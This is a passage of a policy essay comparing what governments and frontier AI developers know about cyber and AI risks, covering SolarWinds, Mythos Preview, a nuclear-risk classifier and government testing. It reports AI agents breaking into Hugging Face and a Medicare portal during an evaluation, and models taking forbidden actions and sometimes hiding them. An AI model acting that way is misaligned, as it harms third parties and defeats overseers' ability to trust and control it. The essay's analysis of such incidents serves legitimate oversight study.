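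These programmes are a better test of bulk sharing than of the NSA's best intelligence. A warning to one company about one server would barely change a count of ten million indicators, even if it saved the company's designs. Individual discoveries are better evidence of who first noticed important attacks and flaws.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that administrators use to manage computer networks. In 2020 spies hid malicious code in Orion's updates, so customers installed it themselves. The spies went on to breach nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies, CyberScoop reported. FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the operation while investigating a breach of its own network.

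Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told Congress that the investigation began in late November 2020, when a security alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee had not registered the phone. More than 100 of them then worked on the case almost around the clock (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc.*).

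FireEye announced on 8 December that hackers had breached its network, but it did not yet know how they had got in. After its investigators exhausted virtually every other lead, they took the SolarWinds software apart and found the hidden code. The company informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published indicators of the intrusion the next day so that others could search for the hackers. It also worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a "kill switch" in the malicious code, although this did not remove the hackers from networks they had already entered.

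Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, complained that the government's "multibillion-dollar" cybersecurity enterprise had not detected the operation before FireEye did. The Washington Times (2021) reported concerns that the government might never have found it on its own. It is hard to believe that intelligence agencies knew and kept quiet, as they sometimes do, while hackers were inside nine federal agencies.

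One agency, the Justice Department, had seen a trace in late May 2020, when it noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system. It did not grasp the significance, according to Wired reporting quoted in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023). The department spotted this on its own network, as a company might have done. FireEye's first clue, the second phone, was hardly more dramatic, but FireEye had the people and tools to investigate it fully.

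FireEye also knew a lot about adversaries. It concluded early on that the attackers probably worked for a foreign intelligence service, partly by comparing the traces they left with its records of thousands of investigations over 17 years. It also had more than 200 intelligence analysts in over 20 countries. Firms that investigate break-ins for companies repeatedly see what hackers did in networks that intelligence agencies have no access to, although an agency that intercepts communications may learn what hackers plan.

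Mandia was describing a success of his own company, FireEye, which sold the kind of investigation he praised. But he did not claim that the private sector could do without the state. He said that only a few government agencies and a handful of companies are in a position to learn of an attack first, and he wanted them to share what they knew, quickly and confidentially. The SolarWinds victims had the evidence on their own machines, but they did not know hackers had breached their networks until law enforcement or a business partner such as FireEye or Microsoft told them.

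### Flaws the NSA reported and flaws it kept

The NSA's reports to Microsoft show the state finding flaws in a company's own code before the company did. In January 2020 the agency announced that it had discovered a critical flaw in Windows 10 and recent versions of Windows Server. The flaw affected the way Windows checks digital certificates, which confirm the source of a program or the identity of a website. An attacker could use it to make malicious code appear to come from a trusted source, according to the NSA's *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020). The agency had told Microsoft, which prepared a patch. In 2021 the NSA also reported critical flaws in Microsoft Exchange.

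Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said the agency had reported flaws to Microsoft before but had never agreed to take public credit. CyberScoop reported that it did so this time to build trust. Because the earlier reports were uncredited, counting only publicly credited discoveries understates how often the state found flaws that a software maker had missed.

According to Schneier's *Critical Windows Vulnerability Discovered by NSA*, journalists asked how long the NSA had known about the Windows flaw and got no answer. The timing matters because the NSA can exploit such a flaw to break into the computers of people it spies on, but only until the flaw is repaired. Having it repaired protects everyone who runs Windows.

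The government decides between these options through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret for spying against the benefit of letting the manufacturer fix it. The policy states that disclosure is clearly in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". But it also allows the government to withhold a flaw for a limited time or take steps short of full disclosure, as ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020) explains. A company cannot argue for disclosure if it does not know that officials are considering a flaw in its software.

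EternalBlue shows what can happen when the government withholds a flaw. It was an NSA exploit, a piece of code that used a serious flaw in Windows to break into computers. The NSA kept the flaw secret for its own use before eventually warning Microsoft, which released a patch in 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then leaked the NSA's hacking tools, including EternalBlue, so anyone could use it against unpatched computers. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread that way and disrupted British hospitals.

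The state can therefore have information that companies need and still withhold it. This weakens the argument for the old partnership more than the poor results of the 2011 pilot do, because faster sharing could correct stale signatures but would not help when an agency has decided to keep a flaw secret from the company for now.

If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right, by April 2026 a company could find flaws in other companies' software as the NSA does, but on a much larger scale. According to the public record, Anthropic was the first to find the thousands of flaws it reported. But the NSA may already have known about some of them and kept them secret to use for spying, in which case the public record would not show it.

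The first step of the argument holds only in a narrower form. The state knew more than most companies about adversaries, especially what it could learn from their communications before an attack, though security firms such as FireEye had some of that knowledge too. Companies knew more than the state about their own networks, where intrusions leave traces. The NSA sometimes knew more about a flaw in a product than its manufacturer did, but this helped the manufacturer only when the government chose to share what it knew.

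## What frontier AI developers know that governments do not

The NSA can find a flaw in Windows without Microsoft's help because it can get a copy and take it apart. It can't do that with an unreleased AI model. Such a model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and outsiders learn about it only from what the developer tells them or lets them test. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its staff had been using an early version for 42 days.

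Some of what a developer learns in weeks like those would fit in a document that an official could read the same afternoon. The rest depends on people who have spent years working with such models and on the computers to run them. A government could therefore receive every file the company has and still be unable to use much of it.

### What a developer learns first

Developers know more than governments about what their models were trained on. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a public document about the model's abilities and risks, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. An official could not tell from that description whether the model was trained on laboratory methods for growing viruses. A full list of the datasets would probably tell her, and she would not need an AI engineer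 to read it.

Written material can also convey training methods, at least in part. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). But staff messages are unlikely to convey the judgement that comes from running hundreds of experiments and seeing most of them fail. A government would need that judgement and an enormous amount of computing power to build a similar model, but it would need much less only to check how a company built one.

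Developers also know what their unreleased models can do. According to AI Frontiers, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before release. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that could reach gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but the public would not get it for months. A company may even prefer to keep a strong model to itself so that it can speed up its own research without helping a rival.

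Developers can easily share test results, but the results are only as good as the tests, and a reader who cannot repeat the tests has to trust the company. Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and evaluates several of them, so it can see an ability emerge and judge how fast it is growing. Government evaluators who receive the model just before release see only its abilities at that point. CAISI was already evaluating some models before release, so AI Frontiers exaggerated when it complained that policymakers were "flying blind". Its proposal to start those evaluations earlier in development is more persuasive.

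Drawing out a model's abilities takes skill, as the case of the agency with the weights and no AI engineers showed. Developers can package some of that skill as software. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered trusted security teams the tools it had built to help its partners find vulnerabilities faster. A government team could run these tools without reinventing the method, but it would still need its own judgement to interpret a poor result.

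The team would also need to pay for computing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the model's early users, which is ten times the annual budget of the US testing centre. Those credits were valued at list price and meant for more than 50 organisations, so they are a poor guide to the cost of one evaluation.

Employees who use a model every day notice things that tests miss. Anthropic worried that Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. It later reported that its models had taken clearly forbidden actions in rare cases, and in even rarer cases had seemed to hide what they had done.

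Written accounts and computer logs can convey episodes like these quite well, but everyday impressions of a model are harder to pass on. Suppose an engineer reports that the model is excellent at repairing code but loses track of long projects. Her colleagues know how careful she is and what she counts as a long project, but an official reading her note does not. Anthropic uses such reports to judge its models' strengths and weaknesses, though it acknowledges they are subjective and not necessarily reliable.

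A developer could easily write down what its safeguards are supposed to block, but the company that runs the service is best placed to find out whether they work, because it can examine the requests they stop and look for the ones they miss. Anthropic planned to test and refine new safeguards on a less dangerous model before giving more people access to Mythos-level abilities. In October 2026 it opened an expanded programme that gives approved security professionals access with fewer blocks. A government could ask for the records of past failures, but to find new ones it would need people skilled at attacking models to keep testing, since each change to the model or its safeguards can create a new way to bypass them.

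Incidents are the easiest of these things to report. A two-page note giving the date, the systems affected and what the model did would give a government most of what it needs to warn the people concerned. The note loses value with each day of delay, as a cyber threat indicator does. The company also can't write it before noticing the incident, which sometimes takes longer than expected.

### Why the state did not build its own models

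Governments could have gained much of this knowledge by training frontier models themselves, and cost is the most obvious reason they didn't. In late 2025, Egan and colleagues cited an expectation that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would invest as much as $320 billion in AI that year. The four companies' total capital spending in 2025 came to about $410 billion, and after the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is more than 70,000 times the US testing centre's annual $10 million.

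The comparison is not quite fair, because the centre only tests models, and much of the companies' money goes on data centres that serve customers. But a government that wanted to train a frontier model would need the same kind of equipment. Egan and colleagues estimate that the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's computing power, and that the private sector holds almost 94 percent of that.

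Gilbert Herrera became director of research at the NSA in 2021, leading a directorate whose job included preventing surprises from new technology. In May 2023 he said in The Record's *The NSA's research chief on emerging tech* (2023) that AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected". He had worked with AI for some time without thinking that it could help with research, and he was beginning to change his mind. About a year later he told MeriTalk that large language models, the type behind ChatGPT, were expensive to create and very cheap to use. An agency that takes that view has a good reason to use somebody else's model. By then the NSA had set up an AI Security Center to protect AI systems in national security networks and at defence companies. The center also offered to help AI companies secure their own models.

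Herrera's first remark suggests that cost is only part of the explanation. If even the NSA's head of research did not foresee how fast the technology would improve, the agency had little reason to ask for the money in time. Governments also lack the people. In a speech, the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, told an industry audience that it had things government "cannot replicate", including the engineering talent to build at scale (UK Government, 2026). The spending figures support his claim, though he had reason to flatter companies whose help he was seeking.

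Axios reported that by April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". That declaration followed a dispute over AI safeguards, and a court had blocked the government from banning Anthropic's technology. The NSA would have had less reason to use a product from a supplier its own department was trying to shut out if it had a secret model that was just as good.

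### Mythos Preview and the choice of early users

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Staff began using the first version on 24 February 2026, and testing showed that the model could exploit many of the flaws it found without human help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that the company was privately warning top US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The date of the first warning is not public, but it came at most 33 days after internal use began. On 10 April Fortune (2026) placed the warnings "at least a month" earlier, but it was relying on the Axios article, which was only 12 days old.

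The warning was quick by the standards of cyber defence, and it came before Anthropic had to tell anyone outside the company. But most officials had to decide how alarmed to be before they could try the model.

On the day of the public announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) says they wanted to make sure the banks knew of the possible risks and were protecting their systems. They also urged the banks to use Mythos to search those systems for weaknesses, according to the Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. The Treasury itself was still seeking access to Mythos. A week after the meeting, the federal government's chief information officer told departments that he was preparing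 safeguards that might let them use a modified version, but gave no date.

Eight days after the announcement, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. The ministers did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic, because the UK AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

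Many financial officials elsewhere had no such test to consult. The model dominated that month's International Monetary Fund meetings in Washington, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us", and Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think there was a framework for governing such things. Some European regulators said they had been left uninformed, since most had not been able to test the model. A senior executive at a big bank in Europe thought the danger was serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but could not yet tell whether they were. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, whose bank did have access, said the model showed "a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be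 fixed".

According to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026), a group convened by the Bank of England announced on 22 April that the British financial industry was prepared for frontier AI. The institutions in the group were judging their own readiness, so the announcement offers little reassurance.

Anthropic decided against a general release of the model and set up Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use it for cyber defence only. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Starting with organisations that maintain software made technical sense because Microsoft, for example, can repair Windows for everybody who uses it, while a bank that finds a flaw in Windows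 has to ask Microsoft for a patch.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By then the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government in the weeks before the expansion, but did not say whether officials influenced which organisations joined.

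Some open-source developers thought the selection was a mistake and wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender could use it, though attackers could then have used it too. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the most striking thing was how much everyone relied on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". His complaint holds whether or not the developers were right. The NSA also decides whom to warn without consulting the public, but it answers to Congress and the president.

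CISA waited longer than many companies for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It was not in the initial rollout, and in June, about two months after JPMorganChase had the model, Defense One cited a report that CISA's access was imminent. Federal technology officials had meanwhile complained privately that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not adequately briefed them on how to use Mythos to scan for vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have solved this problem by granting more access, because briefing the officials was the government's responsibility.

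### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the second case, the developer learned late what its own systems had done. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

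Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, and four days later OpenAI realised that it was probably the source. By then, a week had passed since the attack ended. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack, and two outside organisations published their own findings the same day.

At first, Hugging Face could see the intrusion in its own network but not the evaluation, while OpenAI could examine its agents' records but had not connected them with the attack. The SolarWinds victims similarly had evidence on their machines in 2020 that they did not recognise. OpenAI may have found the link only because Hugging Face had gone public, although its own checks might have found it later. If Hugging Face had said nothing, or had never noticed the intrusion, OpenAI would have had one less reason to look.

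### The Medicare portal

Notifying the affected party took much longer in the third case, which concerned a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The date OpenAI found out is given only as August, so the 84-day delay can't be divided exactly. If OpenAI found out on 1 August, it took 44 days to notice and another 40 to tell the government. If it found out on 31 August, it took 74 days to notice and another 10 to tell the government. Either way, more than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. A rule requiring companies to report quickly once they are aware would not have shortened that part.

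An agency can also be slow to notify a hacked company, partly because it has a secret source to protect, as in the turbine maker's case. OpenAI had no intercepted message to protect, but it may have needed time to establish the facts or take legal advice, or it may have been reluctant to report something embarrassing. We can't tell which from the dates, and a delay of 10 days would need much less explanation than one of 40.

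The agency warning the turbine maker is also reporting someone else's attack to a company that has no power over the agency. OpenAI had to report an episode involving its own technology to a government that could investigate the company, regulate it or stop buying its products.

The recipient's options also differ. A company that receives a hostile address can often settle the matter by searching its own records. Australian officials could search the portal's records for 18 June, if the portal kept them, and might learn what had been opened. But they would depend on OpenAI's records to learn why it happened and whether other sites were involved.

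### When the developer does not know either

OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' work at Hugging Face and at least six weeks to learn of the Medicare access. One could conclude from these delays that developers understand their models too poorly to be called the experts.

Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and of trusting its monitoring of their written reasoning too much. It was not confident that it had found all such problems. The model also did so well on many of the most concrete tests that they no longer measured its limits, and the company had to rely more on trends and staff opinion. It concluded that the model was not dramatically speeding up AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

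However, an information asymmetry can exist even when both parties know little. If a developer could answer 30 of 100 important questions about a new model and the government could answer 5, the developer would be ignorant of most of what matters but would still know six times as much as the government.

The objection weakens the case for relying on disclosure. Even if the developer hands over everything it knows, the government can answer only 30 of the 100 questions. The government also takes on the developer's mistakes. If Anthropic had not noticed its own oversights, an agency reading its test results might have underestimated the model in the same way, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Finding such errors requires new tests, preferably run by people who did not design the old ones.

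Frontier AI developers know far more than governments about how their models were made and how they have behaved so far. But governments also need to know what the models will do in untested circumstances, and developers may have little more than a better-informed guess about that. The second step of the argument for a reversal, that companies know what the state needs to know, therefore overstates what companies know.

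## What governments know about AI risks that developers do not

A developer could predict every answer its model would give and still not know which answers were dangerous. The danger depends on what someone could do with an answer, and in some fields the people who can judge the danger work for governments and must keep what they know secret. This is the most serious objection to the claim that companies know what the state needs to know.

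A developer might hire a physicist to check its model's answer about nuclear weapon design against textbooks. If the answer includes a claim that isn't in them, the physicist can't tell whether the model invented it or worked out something that weapons scientists have kept secret for decades.

If a developer wrongly guesses that harmless physics is dangerous, its model will refuse to help students of nuclear engineering. If it fails to recognise dangerous physics, it may release a model that helps somebody build a bomb, despite reassuring results from its own tests.

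Hiring a former weapons scientist would only partly solve the problem. She might recognise a secret in the model's output, but she couldn't tell her new colleagues that the model was right, because that would reveal the secret. The test also needs computers approved for classified information, because a model might produce such information even if nobody gave it any. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges that governments bring "deep expertise in national security areas" to the testing of its models.

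### Nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber harm

Governments' knowledge advantage over AI developers is largest for nuclear weapons. Only states have built them, so only states know from experience which steps are hard and which mistakes make a design fail.

Biology is different because universities and companies employ most of the people who understand it, and a developer can hire them. But these experts can't easily tell the developer who has tried to make a biological weapon and where those attempts went wrong. Hersman argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that companies need this kind of intelligence to design safeguards against real threats instead of theoretical ones, and that it remains behind "highly classified walls". She has seen such intelligence herself, as a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction.

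However, Hersman also says that demonstrable cases of biological misuse are rare. If so, classified files may contain few of them, and the state could have little evidence for its judgement about what an AI model would add. The same caution applies to chemical weapons. A developer's chemist can check whether a reaction would work, but a government is more likely to know whether anyone has turned its product into a weapon.

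In cyber operations, the developer can find out much more by itself. It can have a model attack a test network and see whether the model gets in. The developer would find it harder to tell whether the same attack would black out a city, because that depends on the electricity company's equipment and how its staff would respond. Agencies that defend infrastructure and plan their own cyber operations have reason to study such questions. The NSA keeps its benchmarks for AI models classified.

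Developers may sometimes be ahead of the NSA even in cryptography, in which the agency has specialised for decades. On 2 December 2026 The Record reported that, according to federal officials, AI firms had disclosed "recent discoveries" on cryptography and the NSA wanted a quicker switch to encryption that can resist quantum computers. The NSA may already have known some of what the firms found. But the episode suggests that the companies supplying AI models also understand some of the damage those models could do.

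### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) have tried to combine what the two sides know. Their work began in April 2024 with red-teaming, in which the agency's experts tried to make Claude 3 Sonnet reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

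After a year of these tests, the two sides began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations. It had to distinguish people who might be trying to develop a nuclear weapon from those asking about reactors, medicine or arms policy.

The NNSA supplied a list of indicators that distinguish the two kinds of conversation, written at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. As with the tearline in a cyber threat report, staff could learn what to look for without learning all the reasons. Anthropic used the list to build a working classifier, which it later ran on part of its real traffic.

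The NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with the NNSA, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the process.

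The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and passed the other 5.2 percent as benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). It did not flag any harmless prompts, and 96.2 percent of its labels were right overall.

These figures are encouraging, but the score on harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it appears. If the only errors were missed harmful prompts, the two percentages imply that about 73 percent of the test set was harmful. In a set of 300 prompts, that leaves about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in every 100 harmless prompts would still have a 45 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

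Real traffic contains a far smaller share of dangerous conversations. Suppose users hold 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 are dangerous. With that error rate, the classifier would catch 9 or 10 of the dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, which somebody would have to sort through. Anthropic saw false alarms after deployment, when events in the Middle East made nuclear weapons a common topic and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these conversations as harmless.

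The classifier also caught some concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Their prompts are a somewhat better test than the invented ones, because they were not written for this classifier. But the red team's members were presumably not weapons scientists either, and a skilled adversary could make a question about weapons look like one about reactors. The classifier also depends on a list that may leave out whatever the NNSA considered too secret to share, and outsiders can't measure how much this limits it.

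Even so, the arrangement avoided two weaknesses of the cyber programmes. The signs that somebody is trying to design a nuclear weapon change slowly, so an indicator that takes a year to prepare is still worth having, whereas an internet address can become useless as an indicator within hours. The NNSA also saw the test results and could correct mistakes, while the analysts behind Enhanced Cybersecurity Services often got no feedback.

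Neither side could have built the classifier alone, because the engineers didn't know which questions should worry them and the NNSA had no access to Claude's traffic and no means to screen it.

### What the national laboratories contribute

The Energy Department's national laboratories helped to develop the classifier. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the NNSA and look after the US nuclear arsenal. Their most obvious contribution to AI testing is their staff, who can write questions that a weapons programme would need to answer and judge the replies.

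They can also ask those questions in laboratories approved for secret work, which can run a model on their own secure computers, keep the answers there and compare them with classified data. In 2024 the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described the department's task as providing "expertise, infrastructure, and facilities" for evaluating AI models. The NNSA was to lead the government's testing for nuclear and radiological risk, while the department coordinated assessments of chemical, biological and other threats.

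The supercomputers at U.S. national laboratories simulate nuclear reactions and the effects of weapons at scales unmatched elsewhere, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In principle, the laboratories could use them to check whether a model's unpublished claim about a weapon is true, which the developer's physicist could not do. But most of the AI work that CSIS describes is scientific research, not safety testing. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer to speed up national security research. This gives its staff experience with frontier models, which is scarce in government.

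On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded the 2024 presidential memorandum that contained the instructions for the NNSA's testing. The published text of its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders a plan for an AI test range and suggests joint red-teaming with companies, but does not repeat the NNSA's leading role in testing AI for nuclear risks. The new memorandum provides for a classified annex, which could give the NNSA that role again.

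### Threats to the developers themselves

Governments' traditional advantage over companies in knowing about cyber threats survives most clearly where AI developers are the targets. A foreign intelligence service might arrange for an engineer to apply for a job at a developer and copy the weights of an unreleased model. The company can check her degree and call her previous employers, but it can't read her messages to the officer paying her, as the NSA might. Its expertise in training models gives it no advantage over companies in other industries in discovering such a plot.

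US intelligence agencies have had orders to look for these threats since 2024. GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI* reports that a memorandum that year made rivals' operations against the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority" and told agencies to give developers timely warnings. According to CSIS, FBI officials say China and other states are targeting US AI companies.

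The replacement memorandum keeps the idea and draws explicitly on cyber defence. It gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with willing companies. These may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and technical support like that which defence contractors receive. The published policy does not show how many useful warnings developers have received. Warnings also help only companies that can act on them, and *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) called America's approach to securing advanced AI "dangerously inadequate".

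Developers can also catch spies who misuse their products. CNAS (2026) describes an espionage campaign in which an AI model did most of the work under human supervision. Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring. An intelligence agency might have known who ordered it, but Anthropic could see the instructions the spies gave its model.

Companies can also notice when rivals distil their models. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimates that US developers are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and would be about 18 months ahead without distillation. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have progressed without distillation, and Chhabra speaks for a company that wants protection from it. It is much easier to believe that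 Anthropic can see suspicious patterns in its own traffic.

A developer can't see how attackers use its model when they run it on their own computers. Incident responders may then be the first to see what the attackers are doing. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that hackers were using tools that automate stages of an attack with large language models. It had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA said the tools made attacks faster and more numerous but didn't change the methods used or the vulnerabilities exploited. It did not disclose the number of incidents, and private security firms also respond to attacks, so the alert is weak evidence that the government knew first.

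### The planned AI information-sharing centre

In cyber defence, many industries exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an ISAC for AI with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the testing centre then called CAISI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it was meant to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence".

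Progress on the AI information-sharing centre has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the centre had opened.

CISA's weakness may be part of the reason. In May, one source told Axios that the agency was short of resources and leadership, and another complained that its staff no longer seemed free to work with industry as they once had (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). The White House formed a new AI task force in the autumn, but Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Experts in Geller's *As the White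 House touts its AI task force* (2026) warned that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Perhaps a new centre was never the best idea. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for information technology companies, responded to the plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. A new centre would compete with IT-ISAC for members, but using existing centres would at least avoid a long wait. By contrast, ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that the AI sector lacks ways to share information because the government has not formally recognised it as critical infrastructure.

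The Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which the White House announced in July 2026, is meant to stop companies duplicating work on the same software flaws, and engineers from industry and government decide which flaws to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). This helps a bank with flawed software, but it does not tell an AI developer that a job applicant is a spy.

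The planned centre also might not give developers the secret knowledge about weapons that they need. Hersman observes that such centres deal with cyber incidents and vulnerabilities, not classified threats. She proposes a separate "AI Threat Fusion Center", where cleared people from companies and agencies could exchange secrets, starting with biological risks. She expects clearances to be slow and limited to US citizens, which would exclude many of the developers' staff. Companies also have a reason to withhold findings about weapons, because sharing them may break export control law.

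### Who knows most about what

The argument that the asymmetry has reversed is strongest for knowledge of the system itself. In cyber defence, the NSA could warn a company about an attacker without knowing the company's products well, but in frontier AI the government needs to know about the system, and the developer controls access to it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States is a leading customer of a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

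Governments still know more than developers about adversaries, because intelligence agencies can discover plans that a victim cannot see. Knowledge of the harm has shifted only partly towards developers. Governments still clearly know more about nuclear weapons, but developers are now discovering things about cyber risks that agencies want to know. The certainty ratings in the table are judgements based on public evidence, and secret evidence could change them.

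| Object of knowledge | Cyber defence | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary | The state leads most companies, but the best security firms sometimes find attackers first. **Certainty: moderate** | The state leads on foreign plans to steal models or infiltrate developers. Developers lead on misuse of their own services. **Certainty: moderate** |
| The system | Companies lead on their own networks and usually on their own code, though the NSA has found flaws they missed. **Certainty: high** | Developers lead by a wide margin, especially before release. **Certainty: high** |
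| The harm | Neither leads overall. Operators know their own equipment, and the state knows more about what hostile states could do to it. **Certainty: low** | The state leads on nuclear weapons. **Certainty: high.** It probably leads on biological and chemical weapons. **Certainty: moderate.** Neither clearly leads on advanced cyber risk. **Certainty: low** |

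## How government testing of frontier models works

Developers know more about their own models than governments do, and testing is the main way for a government to narrow that gap. In the United States and Britain, the government normally needs the developer's consent to test a model before its release. The developer also has some control over almost everything that follows, from which version evaluators receive to what changes in response to their findings.

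### The testing agreements

The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, made the first US agreements in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. The centre later renegotiated these agreements to reflect the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary. In May 2026 the centre, by then renamed CAISI, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

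The new agreements cover joint research as well as testing, and NIST described CAISI as industry's main government contact for both. NIST announced the agreements without mentioning a deadline for supplying a model or a penalty for failing to supply one. Developers can choose whether to sign and can negotiate the terms.

In May, NIST reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It did not break the total down by company, say how long the tests took or count the changes that developers made in response. The total is hard to interpret without these details, because forty quick checks of finished products would be worth much less than ten long studies of models still in development.

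### What evaluators receive

In the simplest form of access, evaluators use an account to send the model requests, much as a customer would, while the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer may be able to see these requests. This matters little when evaluators are testing the model on ordinary software, but it means they could not ask a question based on secret weapons research. The May agreements therefore allow for testing in classified settings, as the National Nuclear Security Administration had already done with Claude in 2024. The developer has to be willing to let its model run there.

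To find out what a model can do, evaluators need a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. They also need the ordinary version to see what a criminal could realistically get from the finished product.

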